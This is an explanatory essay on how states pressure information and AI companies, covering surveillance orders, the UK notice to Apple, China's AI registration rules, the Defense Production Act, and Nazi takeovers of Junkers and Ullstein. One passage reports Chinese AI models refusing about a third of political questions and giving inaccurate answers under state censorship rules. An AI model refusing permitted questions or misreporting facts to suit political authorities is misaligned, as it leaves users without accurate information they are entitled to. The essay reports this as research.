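# How governments and information companies can come to serve one another, and what advanced AI changes

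## The parties and what it means for one to serve the other

An information company is a firm whose main business is carrying, storing, processing or generating information. Telegraph companies and publishers were early examples, and social media platforms, cloud providers and AI developers are recent ones. Every government regulates such firms, and nearly every government also uses them to reach its citizens, trace suspects and, increasingly, run its own offices. When does a firm's obedience to the state, or a state's reliance on a firm, make one the instrument of the other?

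One party is subservient to another when it does what the other wants on matters where law and its own interests would otherwise let it refuse. Ordinary obedience, such as paying taxes or following safety rules, does not count. A phone company that hands over a customer's records because a valid law requires it is complying, but if no law requires it and the company acts out of fear for its licence, it is subservient, at least on that occasion. A government body can also be subservient to a firm, as when a ministry drops an investigation because the suspect firm runs the ministry's computers. Political scientists speak of capture when a public body comes to serve the firms it should govern.

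A lever is anything a government can give, withhold or do to a firm in order to change its conduct, such as a contract, a licence or a prosecution. Officials can use a lever through a formal order, meaning a demand with a stated legal basis, which a court can in principle review. They can also use informal pressure, meaning a threat or hint with no formal order behind it, which American lawyers call "jawboning". For example, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael, a senior US defence official, vowed in an interview to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. An export control is a formal order once issued, but the vow was only a warning and gave companies no order to challenge in court.

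Sometimes a firm cooperates early, meaning that it gives a government something the government has not yet demanded or could not legally compel. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, found media self-censorship growing in 39 countries over the past decade. The report describes self-censorship as a way for media to head off direct censorship or persecution. An editor who drops an article for that reason has compared the likely consequences of printing it and of staying silent, and the government may never learn that the article existed.

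Authoritarian ends are uses of power that shield rulers from removal or criticism, such as mass surveillance, censorship and the punishment of opponents. An elected government can pursue them, and much of what a dictatorship does is ordinary governing. They are separate from subservience, since a firm may give in to a government out of fear over something harmless, and an owner who admires the ruler may censor the opposition without any pressure.

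### Telling subservience from ordinary regulation

Four questions help tell the two apart. Does the demand rest on public law? Can an independent court review it? Does it apply equally to rivals and critics? Can the firm bear the consequences of refusing?

The first three questions have a basis in the Venice Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025). The Commission advises the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, on constitutional law, and the Council's Committee of Ministers endorsed the checklist in May 2026. On the first question, the Commission holds that law must define the powers of public authorities and that officials must stay within them. On the second, it accepts that officials need discretion but wants the law to define its scope and a court or another independent body to control its use. To assess equality, it asks whether an authority has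 treated people in relevantly similar situations differently and, if so, whether the difference serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

The fourth question follows from the definition of subservience. A right to sue is worth little to a company that will be bankrupt before the hearing. A company can usually bear something like legal fees plus a penalty that the law fixed in advance and in proportion to the offence. Losing its operating licence or largest customer, or having its founder imprisoned, is usually unbearable. Whether a penalty is bearable also depends on the firm, since a fine that a global platform pays out of a morning's revenue can bankrupt a small publisher.

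Three invented cases illustrate these questions. In the first, a tax office audits a messaging company because the office audits every firm above a certain turnover once every three years. A statute authorizes the audits, a tax court hears appeals, and the company's rivals face the same audits. If the company disputes the bill, it pays legal fees and perhaps some interest. The company obeys the government, but nobody would call it the government's instrument.

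In the second case, police investigating a kidnapping bring the same company a judge's warrant to intercept one suspect's calls. The company cannot simply decline, but it can ask a court to set the warrant aside before it faces a penalty for contempt. The statute is public, and other carriers receive warrants on the same terms. So the company is not subservient, even though it passes on private conversations. The case is less comfortable than the audit, though, because the wiretap has to be secret, and the suspect cannot object to something he doesn't know about. The conclusion would also change if the warrant covered every customer in the capital, or if the president could dismiss the judge at will.

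In the third case, the company's chief executive criticises the communications minister and tax inspectors arrive the next day. They come from the same office as in the first case and use the same statute and forms. The demand has a legal basis on paper, but a Council of Europe recommendation that the Venice Commission cites lets authorities use a power only for the purpose for which they hold it, and a tax statute exists to collect tax. A court may correct the final bill without examining why the inspectors came. The question about rivals and critics matters most here. If the inspectors did not visit competitors with similar accounts and less outspoken executives, the audit looks like punishment, and the company can probably end it just by keeping silent about the minister.

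Timing alone doesn't show that the audit was a response to the criticism, since the office may have set the date months earlier. Better evidence would be a selection list dated before the speech, the treatment of comparable firms, the reasons the office gave at the time, and what happened to the audit once the criticism stopped. Weighing this evidence still takes a good deal of judgement. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission* warns against treating the checklist's questions as a test with right and wrong answers, because a rule that makes sense in one legal system can do great harm in another. The same caution applies to these four kinds of evidence. One bad sign is a reason to look harder, and several together make a case that the audit was a response to the criticism.

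### Democratic, authoritarian and mixed regimes

An appeal to a court is more useful in some countries than in others. V-Dem sorts states into four types, which Our World in Data (2026) summarises. In an electoral democracy, citizens can take part in meaningful, free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy adds individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multi-party elections that are not free and fair, and a closed autocracy does not let citizens choose their rulers in multi-party elections. Nord and colleagues counted 31 liberal and 56 electoral democracies at the end of 2025, along with 57 electoral and 35 closed autocracies. The totals of 87 democracies and 92 autocracies are uncertain because 21 countries lie so close to the dividing line that measurement error could move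 them across it.

"Mixed regime" is a looser term for a state whose government could still lose an election but has enough control over the media, the courts or the regulators to make losing unlikely. Many countries near V-Dem's line between autocracy and democracy fit that description to some degree. Indonesia and Mexico fall just on the autocratic side, and Kenya and Nigeria just on the democratic side. Russia also counts as an electoral autocracy, but "authoritarian" is a plainer word for it because its elections do not threaten its ruler. The Tuesday audit is well suited to mixed regimes because they have enough working law to make a punishment look routine.

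A country's type of regime does not determine how its government and a particular company deal with each other. Nord and colleagues reclassified the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy for 2025. They found its elections largely unchanged, but their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in one year. A company that wants to refuse an administration relies on those constraints. The 39 countries with growing media self-censorship include Britain and the United States as well as Belarus and Vietnam.

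### How an AI product reaches its users, and where a government can step in

An AI product begins with chips, specialised processors that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations at once. Very few firms make the best ones. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026, and say that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A government can license chip exports or decide who buys chips first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving a US-led allied partnership priority access to the newest chips. Private developers could then no longer train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, even though no law would forbid it. The paper concedes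 that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one.

The chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity, so planning offices and grid operators have a say early on. Data centres are also hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists satellite images, the study of power infrastructure and chip sales records as ways to check where the hardware has gone. Most governments have little to control at this stage, because two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to an estimate used in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

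The next stage is training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful answers. Further rounds of training shape what it will and will not do. A government can require tests and reports, or press for particular behaviour, which outsiders would struggle to detect in the finished model. Executive Order 14110 required developers of large models in the United States to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. The order was no longer in force at the time of writing.

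At release the developer chooses who may use the model, and officials may ask for pre-release access, meaning use of the model before the public or other customers have it. In June 2026 the US government intervened at this stage in two ways, by formal order and by request. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. The administration asked another developer, OpenAI, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*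 (2026).

By the autumn the administration had a framework for reviewing new models but had not published the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. On the four questions, the framework does badly on public law, since a firm cannot check a demand against rules it has never seen, and on equal treatment of rivals.

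Developers keep control of most frontier models after release because the models stay on computers that the developers run or rent, and customers reach them over the internet. A developer can update a model, tighten its filters or cut off a customer at any time, and a government with leverage over the developer can make it do so. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June order that a state, even an ally, can lose access to foreign models within days. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download the weights and run a copy. Neither the developer nor its government can recall those copies, so anyone who wants to control such a model has to act before its release.

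### Why rulers have needed so many people, and a few firms

Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Rulers have very little of this ability on their own. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and heads of companies have depended on boards and senior executives. Leaders also depend on the soldiers and clerks who carry out decisions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The profile also notes that even a selfish government has some reason to look after its people, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel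 less.

Each of these people can refuse, leak or work slowly. Many rulers have still found enough people willing to cooperate, so the need for cooperation has restrained some rulers more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems that follow a ruler's commands could take over the work of officials who could refuse.

Information companies hold a similar power to refuse, but far fewer people control it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls these companies *Surveillance Intermediaries*, firms "on whose cooperation government surveillance relies". The standard example is Apple, which in 2016 challenged a court order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. *Developments in the Law* (2018), in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes such companies as able to decide how easily investigators reach people's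 data. Google went further and changed its own product to shut off a disputed surveillance method while courts were still arguing over whether it was legal. Tech Policy Press presents this as worrying because a company's managers made a decision that judges or legislators might have made. Another worry is that a government that wants a platform's data may need to persuade only a handful of executives, which is easier than winning over thousands of clerks one by one.

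### Dependence in both directions

Governments and AI firms hold different kinds of power, and neither kind cancels the other. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, and have legal authority over the firms, while a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. The relationship between the two can range from capture at one extreme to soft nationalization at the other, where the government controls a private firm's important decisions without owning the firm.

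A government and a firm can also depend on each other at the same time. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that in August 2026 the White House was working out secret safety measures with AI companies, which were offering ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. The officials, in turn, needed the companies' knowledge to write rules for those same companies. Firms can also try to influence the public. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, and cites a case in which one of them apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

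With some changes, the four questions also apply to a state that relies on a firm. Does the firm's position rest on a contract that the public can read? Can a court or parliament examine it? Did rivals have a fair chance at the work? Could the state change suppliers at a price it can afford? The Venice Commission supports this reversal in principle. It wants legislatures to regulate, and courts to supervise, private actors whose power is comparable to a state's.

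A government and a company that depend on each other can sometimes restrain each other, when each can refuse the other without serious harm to itself. But they can also make deals at other people's expense. A firm might give the government its users' data in return for protection from competitors, and neither side would have reason to complain.

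## Legal orders and secrecy

Many formal orders to information companies concern surveillance, and the companies have to keep them secret. A company can still challenge such an order in court, but it may have to do so alone, at short notice and under threat of a daily fine.

### The parts of a surveillance order

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how such an order works. It lets American intelligence agencies target foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies don't need a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves general procedures once a year. The agencies then pick their targets and direct American companies to turn over those people's calls, emails and texts, as Fortune (2026) describes.

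The company must carry out the directive in secret, so it cannot warn the customer. If it refuses, it risks a fine of $250,000 a day (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). If it obeys, the law protects it from lawsuits by its customers. The U.S. Code's rules on protecting those who assist intelligence agencies cover landlords and custodians as well as communications firms. A company that objects can petition the surveillance court, which has 30 days to rule. Because refusing risks a daily fine and obeying carries almost no legal risk, a company's lawyers will usually advise it to obey, even if they think the customer has a good case.

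Such orders can remain in force after the law that authorised them lapses. Congress failed to renew Section 702, and the law's repeal took effect on 12 June 2026. Directives already in force continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on the programme, says they expire in March 2027. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Fortune that some companies might now insist on a court order that specifically compels them. In mid-November Congress still had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

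Secrecy also deprives a company of allies. If it refuses a demand publicly, customers can back it, newspapers can investigate, and rivals facing the same problem can join the case. A gag order keeps all of them from learning of the demand. Resisting also earns the company no credit with customers, who can't tell whether it fought for a year or gave in within the hour. The need to keep a suspect from learning of a wiretap justifies hiding his name and the method used, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how a government interprets a statute or that it has required a company to redesign a product.

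### Yahoo in the surveillance court

In November 2007 Yahoo, then one of the world's largest email providers, refused to obey directives under the Protect America Act, the short-lived forerunner of Section 702. The government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued mainly that the directives violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department, which released the case files, summarise the outcome in their *Statement by the ODNI and the U.S. DOJ on the Declassification* (2014). On 25 April 2008 the court held that foreign intelligence was an exception to the usual warrant requirement and that the government's procedures protected Americans well enough, and it ordered Yahoo to comply.

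Yahoo did not see everything the judges saw. The list of documents includes several government briefs filed *ex parte*, meaning for the court alone. Years later Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, complained that parts of the file were still "unknown even to our team", as ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* reported.

Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime. The court refused on 9 May, and the government filed a motion for contempt the same day. It sought a fine of $250,000 for each day of refusal, and ITPro reported that the sum would double every week. On that schedule, the total would have reached about $57 billion by 22 August, when the appeal court ruled, more than the $44.6 billion Microsoft had offered for Yahoo that February. No court imposed the fine, because Yahoo filed a report on its compliance on 14 May. Yahoo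 had begun to comply three months before the appeal ruling, under threat of civil contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

Yahoo lost the appeal, but the court accepted that it could make arguments based on its customers' rights. That mattered because the customers did not know about the surveillance, so they could not have brought a case themselves.

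The appeal court published an edited opinion in January 2009 without naming the company. The government cleared Yahoo's name for release only in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked details of PRISM, the programme through which the NSA obtained communications from Yahoo and other internet companies. PRISM's legal basis was Section 702, and Bell told reporters that the court had upheld that section's forerunner in Yahoo's case, according to PBS. Until 2013, Yahoo could not tell its users that it had gone to court for them. Other technology companies had already heard about the defeat. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reported that officials, with the court's permission, had shown them documents from the case to persuade them to hand over data.

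The answers to the four questions are mixed in Yahoo's case. The statute was public, though its interpretation was not, and a court examined the directives before Yahoo obeyed. The fine was far more than any company could afford. Still, Yahoo was complying with a court's ruling, so it was not subservient in the sense used here. The companies that gave in after seeing Yahoo's file are harder to classify. They may have thought the law was settled or wanted to avoid the costs Yahoo faced.

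Yahoo's case still discourages challenges. The company had also argued that its directives expired with the Protect America Act in February 2008. The court rejected that argument, and the Brennan Center cites the rejection as the reason companies must keep obeying directives after the 2026 lapse. According to McDaniel, advocates on all sides expect new challenges to fail.

### Lavabit and the locked iPhone

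Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 410,000 users, and its owner, Ladar Levison, ran it almost alone. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record the metadata of one account, meaning who wrote to whom and when. The account was Snowden's, though Levison could not say so for years. When Levison did not install the monitoring, the government obtained a warrant for the private encryption keys that protected all of Lavabit's traffic. He offered to collect the one user's metadata himself, for a fee, but prosecutors refused. He then delivered the keys on paper in type too small to use, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them electronically.

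Levison gave up the keys after two days and closed the company on 8 August 2013. He told his users that he could not explain why. Supporters came forward, but the service had already closed. In *In re Under Seal* (2014), a federal appeal court upheld the contempt ruling. It did not decide whether the government may demand keys to everyone's messages in order to read one person's, because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court, where he had no lawyer for part of the case.

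Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 took place in public. A magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode of the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone without the phone erasing itself. The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple published an open letter to its customers within hours. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others filed briefs supporting it, and a judge in Brooklyn ruled in a separate case that the Act did not give courts this power. The day before the hearing in late March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone, and it dropped the case a week later.

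After the dispute became public, the Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. But Apple had time, expert allies and a hearing date, and it faced no daily fine while it argued. It was also much richer than Lavabit, so it is unclear from the two cases how much of the difference came from openness and how much from money. The courts never settled whether a government can force a company to write new software.

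### Britain's order to Apple

In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the ability to assist investigators. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve the notice. Officials still need a separate warrant to see anyone's messages, because the notice itself releases no data. Recipients may not disclose the notice, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, and FIPR (2025), a British internet policy foundation, adds that this ban covers even disclosures to legislatures such as the US Congress.

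In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups on the user's own devices, so that Apple cannot read them. According to Computer Weekly, a tribunal document that sets out "assumed facts" for argument describes a demand covering all data that Apple's users store on iCloud. The magazine's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the order applied to customers anywhere in the world. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, said Apple could build a way in or switch the feature off for British users. In February Apple switched it off for new British users and told existing ones that they would have to disable it later.

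The *Washington Post* had revealed the notice two weeks earlier. Without that leak, British customers would have lost a security feature with no explanation. Apple took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, and the government asked the judges to keep the claim's existence secret. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) note in their November judgment that the tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties.

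The most effective pressure on the Home Office came from the US government. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Within weeks the *Financial Times* reported a second notice, which Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, described as covering only British customers. The US government had by then protected its own citizens' data, and the *Financial Times* quoted British officials as saying that it was no longer pressing them to withdraw the demand. The British government had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but, according to two members of Congress, had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

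The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the judges ruled that the parties could publicly confirm that the notice exists, which the Home Office had argued would harm national security. The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The Home Office had therefore been able to give journalists its account while Apple had to stay silent.

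The tribunal heard the secrecy dispute in three parts: one in public, one without the campaign groups that had joined the case, and one without either the groups or Apple. A lawyer instructed by the tribunal argued in place of the absent parties. The contents of the notice are still secret, and the judges have not yet considered whether it is lawful. They should hear that question in the first half of 2027, partly in public. The public part should include Apple's argument that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers. On 21 November new British users still could not turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

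Defending the government's position, a spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that judges can already authorise entry to a criminal's home and that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a strong argument for a public law with judicial warrants, but a weaker one for hiding the notice, because voters cannot hold a government to account for a decision it will not admit it made. Apple withdrew the feature instead of building the access, which Martin judges probably amounted to compliance.

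### China and Russia

China's National Intelligence Law came into force in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn of it secret. Intelligence agencies may ask anyone for help, and obstructing their work can bring up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges. The law also requires the agencies to respect citizens' rights, and people can report abuses, but only to a higher agency or another government department. It provides no procedure for a company to ask an independent court to cancel a request.

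People disagree about how much Article 7 adds. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, gave American regulators a legal opinion that Chinese law did not empower the state to order back doors into its products. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered little, since Chinese courts do not restrain the Communist Party's leadership on such questions. Clarke's argument is stronger. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal have often been too accommodating to their governments, but Yahoo and Apple could make the government answer them there, and no comparable case from China is publicly known. Chinese companies may still refuse some orders, but they have nowhere to do so openly.

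Russia can intercept communications without going through the company. Under its SORM system, phone and internet providers must install equipment at their own expense that connects their networks directly to the Federal Security Service (FSB). Officers need a judge's authorisation to listen in, but they do not have to show it to the provider, which cannot see whose calls they are intercepting. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement made abuse especially easy and violated the right to privacy. It also noted a rule against logging interceptions, and found that Russian judges often approved requests without checking the grounds for suspicion. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

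Under Section 702 or a British notice, a provider receives a demand and can question it, whereas a Russian provider installs the SORM equipment once and then has no individual demands to refuse. The British government stresses that it "never has direct access to a company's communications systems", which matters because direct access removes the provider's chance to object. But a demand can go too far even without direct access. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), about an FSB order to the messaging service Telegram, the same European court held that forcing a provider to weaken encryption for all users was disproportionate. Britain is still a party to the Convention, and Apple's challenge relies partly on Convention rights.

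Oversight of state AI systems can be weak in democracies as well as autocracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance and related state uses in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same enabling features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected large differences between types of regime. Systems under the direct control of executive authorities often escaped formal oversight. Six cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and all six were chosen partly because public documents on them existed in English.

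### Political tests for Chinese AI models

Chinese AI developers also need official approval for what their products tell people. Since August 2023, rules have required companies offering generative AI services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024.

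A technical document from February 2024 describes how companies prepare for the assessment. They must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those put to it. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. A developer therefore cannot pass by blocking every political topic, and has to teach the model which answers are acceptable.

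*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how four Chinese models and five American ones answered 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked repeatedly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, they tended to write less and make more errors. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22 per cent of the time, compared with at most 10 per cent for any American model.

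China's internet is already censored, so a model trained on Chinese text might avoid these subjects without anyone telling it to. Pan and Xu found larger gaps between Chinese and American models than between the two languages, which suggests that training data is only part of the cause. But researchers who test a finished model cannot tell whether its developer followed a rule, guessed what officials wanted, or went further than it had to. Several of the models they tested are also a few generations old.

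Registration satisfies two of the four questions, since the rules are public and apply equally to competitors. But there is no independent review, and a company that refuses can't offer its product to the Chinese public. Registration also shows a limit of the definition of subservience. A Chinese developer that censors only as much as the law requires is complying with the law, but it still helps shield the country's rulers from criticism. A government that can write such laws, with no court able to strike them down, has little need for subservient companies.

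### What the Defense Production Act can require

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the American president broad power over industry. The president can require a company to accept a government order that is necessary for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders, and can direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. If obeying causes a company to break other contracts, the Act protects it from liability. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. Presidents have used the Act for metals and, during the Covid pandemic, for medical supplies. It was also the legal basis for the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110.

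In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It is unsettled how far the Act reaches into an AI company. The government's case is strongest for a model that the developer already sells. An official could place a priority order for access to it, much as for any other service, and the company would have to serve the government before other customers. It is less clear whether the government could override the developer's terms of use. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its ban on certain uses is one of those terms. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and a court might decide that "terms of sale" means only price and delivery.

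A demand to retrain the model would go further. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A developer could say that it has never made a version of the model without safeguards. The government could reply that many developers adapt models for large customers, so retraining is a service they already perform. The developer might also argue that the First Amendment bars officials from dictating what its model will and won't say. Apple made a similar argument about software in 2016, but the FBI withdrew its demand before the court ruled on that argument.

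The president can no longer requisition property under the 1950 Act, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Officials would therefore have to present a handover of the weights as a purchase or an allocation. Most leading American developers do not sell the weights of their best models, so they could again reply that the government was ordering something they do not supply.

Even a government that won in court might not get what it wanted. The blogger jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier lab but disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials could hardly specify the result of retraining precisely enough to enforce it. A model obtained today would also fall behind newer ones within months. In jhallard's invented scenario, the company eventually delivers the altered model, but the work takes twice as long as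 usual because its engineers have stopped working late, and several senior researchers resign. Proving to a judge that the engineers could have worked faster would be much harder than proving that the company had failed to deliver the model.

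## Control through owners, managers and staff

A company can respond to a government order by doing exactly what it says and nothing more. A government avoids this problem if it controls the people who run the company, because a loyal owner or chief executive can work out what the government wants and act on matters that no official has thought of. The courts also have little to review, because a company does not sue over its own decisions. Governments have gained this kind of control by replacing owners, taking shares with special rights, placing officials in firms, removing or protecting chief executives, and threatening employees who live within reach of the police.

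### Junkers and Ullstein

The German state's takeover of Hugo Junkers's aircraft firm is unusually well documented, although the firm was not an information company. Junkers had built the first all-metal aircraft in 1915. Byers (2002), in *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, traces his conflict with the state to the First World War, when army officials decided that he put his own interests above theirs. In 1932, when the firm was insolvent, the Transport Ministry withheld payments to it, and the creditors put the aircraft factory under new management. Junkers still owned most of the shares and personally owned the patents, which the army wanted so that other manufacturers could build his designs.

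After the Nazis took power in January 1933, Junkers told Hermann Göring, the new head of aviation, that he was ready to serve the state. The government could probably have bought aircraft from him under an ordinary contract. But Göring's deputy, Erhard Milch, who had once worked for Junkers, demanded the patents and the dismissal of employees he considered security risks. Junkers refused. On 23 March police arrested his chosen successor, his son-in-law and one of his engineers, and accused them of setting up communist cells. Junkers resigned from management in April and signed over the patents in June.

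Milch then tried to get shares in the firm. At a meeting on 3 October, legal experts warned that treason charges against Junkers would not be valid, but Milch decided to use the threat anyway. Two weeks later police brought Junkers, who was 74, from Bavaria to Dessau. A prosecutor and the head of the local chamber of commerce kept him in a meeting from eight in the evening until two in the morning. They told him that a criminal case would begin the next day unless he gave up 51 per cent of the firm, and he agreed.

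The government officially accused Junkers of revealing military secrets. In 1934 Germany's highest court refused to hear the case for lack of evidence. The Air Ministry then had the law changed so that nobody could build aircraft without its permission and it could take over private firms for "reasonable compensation". Junkers died in February 1935, and his widow sold the remaining shares within three months.

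Junkers cared most about research and ran the factory as a set of craft workshops, so Milch could not have got mass production by ordering him to provide it. The new chairman, Heinrich Koppenberg, knew nothing about aviation but a lot about assembly lines. He compared the factory to a "plumber's shop" and rebuilt it for mass production within months. By 1938 the company had more than 43,000 workers, according to Byers.

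The Nazi takeover of Ullstein, a Berlin publisher with nearly 10,000 employees, began with its staff. The Nazis had long attacked the owners, a liberal Jewish family. *Der Ullstein-Verlag während des Nationalsozialismus (1933–1945)* (Berndt, 2020) recounts that after the election of March 1933, the propaganda ministry demanded that Ullstein dismiss its general director and threatened to ban more of its newspapers. The family appointed a non-Jewish chairman, Richard Müller, perhaps hoping for a figurehead. Instead, Müller and a new political director, Eduard Stadtler, drove out Jewish journalists, and by October about 70 editors, roughly one in three, had lost their jobs. Stadtler reported on the company to Hitler in person. Unlike a censor stopping individual articles, Müller and Stadtler could change who wrote them, and the public saw only a company dismissing its own staff.

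The Ullstein family still owned all the shares in its publishing company. Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the central bank, proposed moving a majority of the voting shares to non-Jewish investors, but the family transferred only a small part, to friends, with an option to buy it back. The government then attacked the company's income. In April 1934 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, mocked the German press for its uniformity. The editor of *Grüne Post*, an Ullstein weekly that had printed more than 700,000 copies an issue, published a reply, and Goebbels banned the paper for three months. Max Winkler, a financial agent who would not say whom he represented, offered the family 6 million marks for the shares. On 7 June he gave them until six that evening to sign. Fritz Ross, who negotiated for the family, later testified that if they had refused, they would have been sent to a concentration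 camp.

Ullstein's accountant put the company's value at about 60 million marks. That figure may be high, because he based it on profits from 1927 to 1931 and gave it to support the family's claim for restitution. But the business was profitable again in 1934, and Winkler had authority to pay only the nominal value of the shares.

Winkler's firm, Cautio, was buying for the Nazi party's publishing house. The new owners kept the Ullstein name until November 1937 so that readers and advertisers would not notice the change. Cautio also secretly bought film companies for the state, according to *Covert Nationalization*, a history of the German film industry. Hidden ownership gave the regime an audience that would have been harder to keep if it had banned the papers or made them openly Nazi. In 1940 the combined circulation of the publisher's newspapers and magazines passed 10 million for the first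 time.

### How free other German firms were

Most German companies kept their owners under the Nazis, but historians disagree about how much those owners could still decide. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms had ample scope to plan their own production and investment. The state rationed materials and issued licences, but even for war projects it usually offered firms a choice of contracts instead of using force. It did so partly because it believed that private property made firms more efficient. *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, a 2008 collection edited by Buchheim, also found that firms had a high degree of autonomy.

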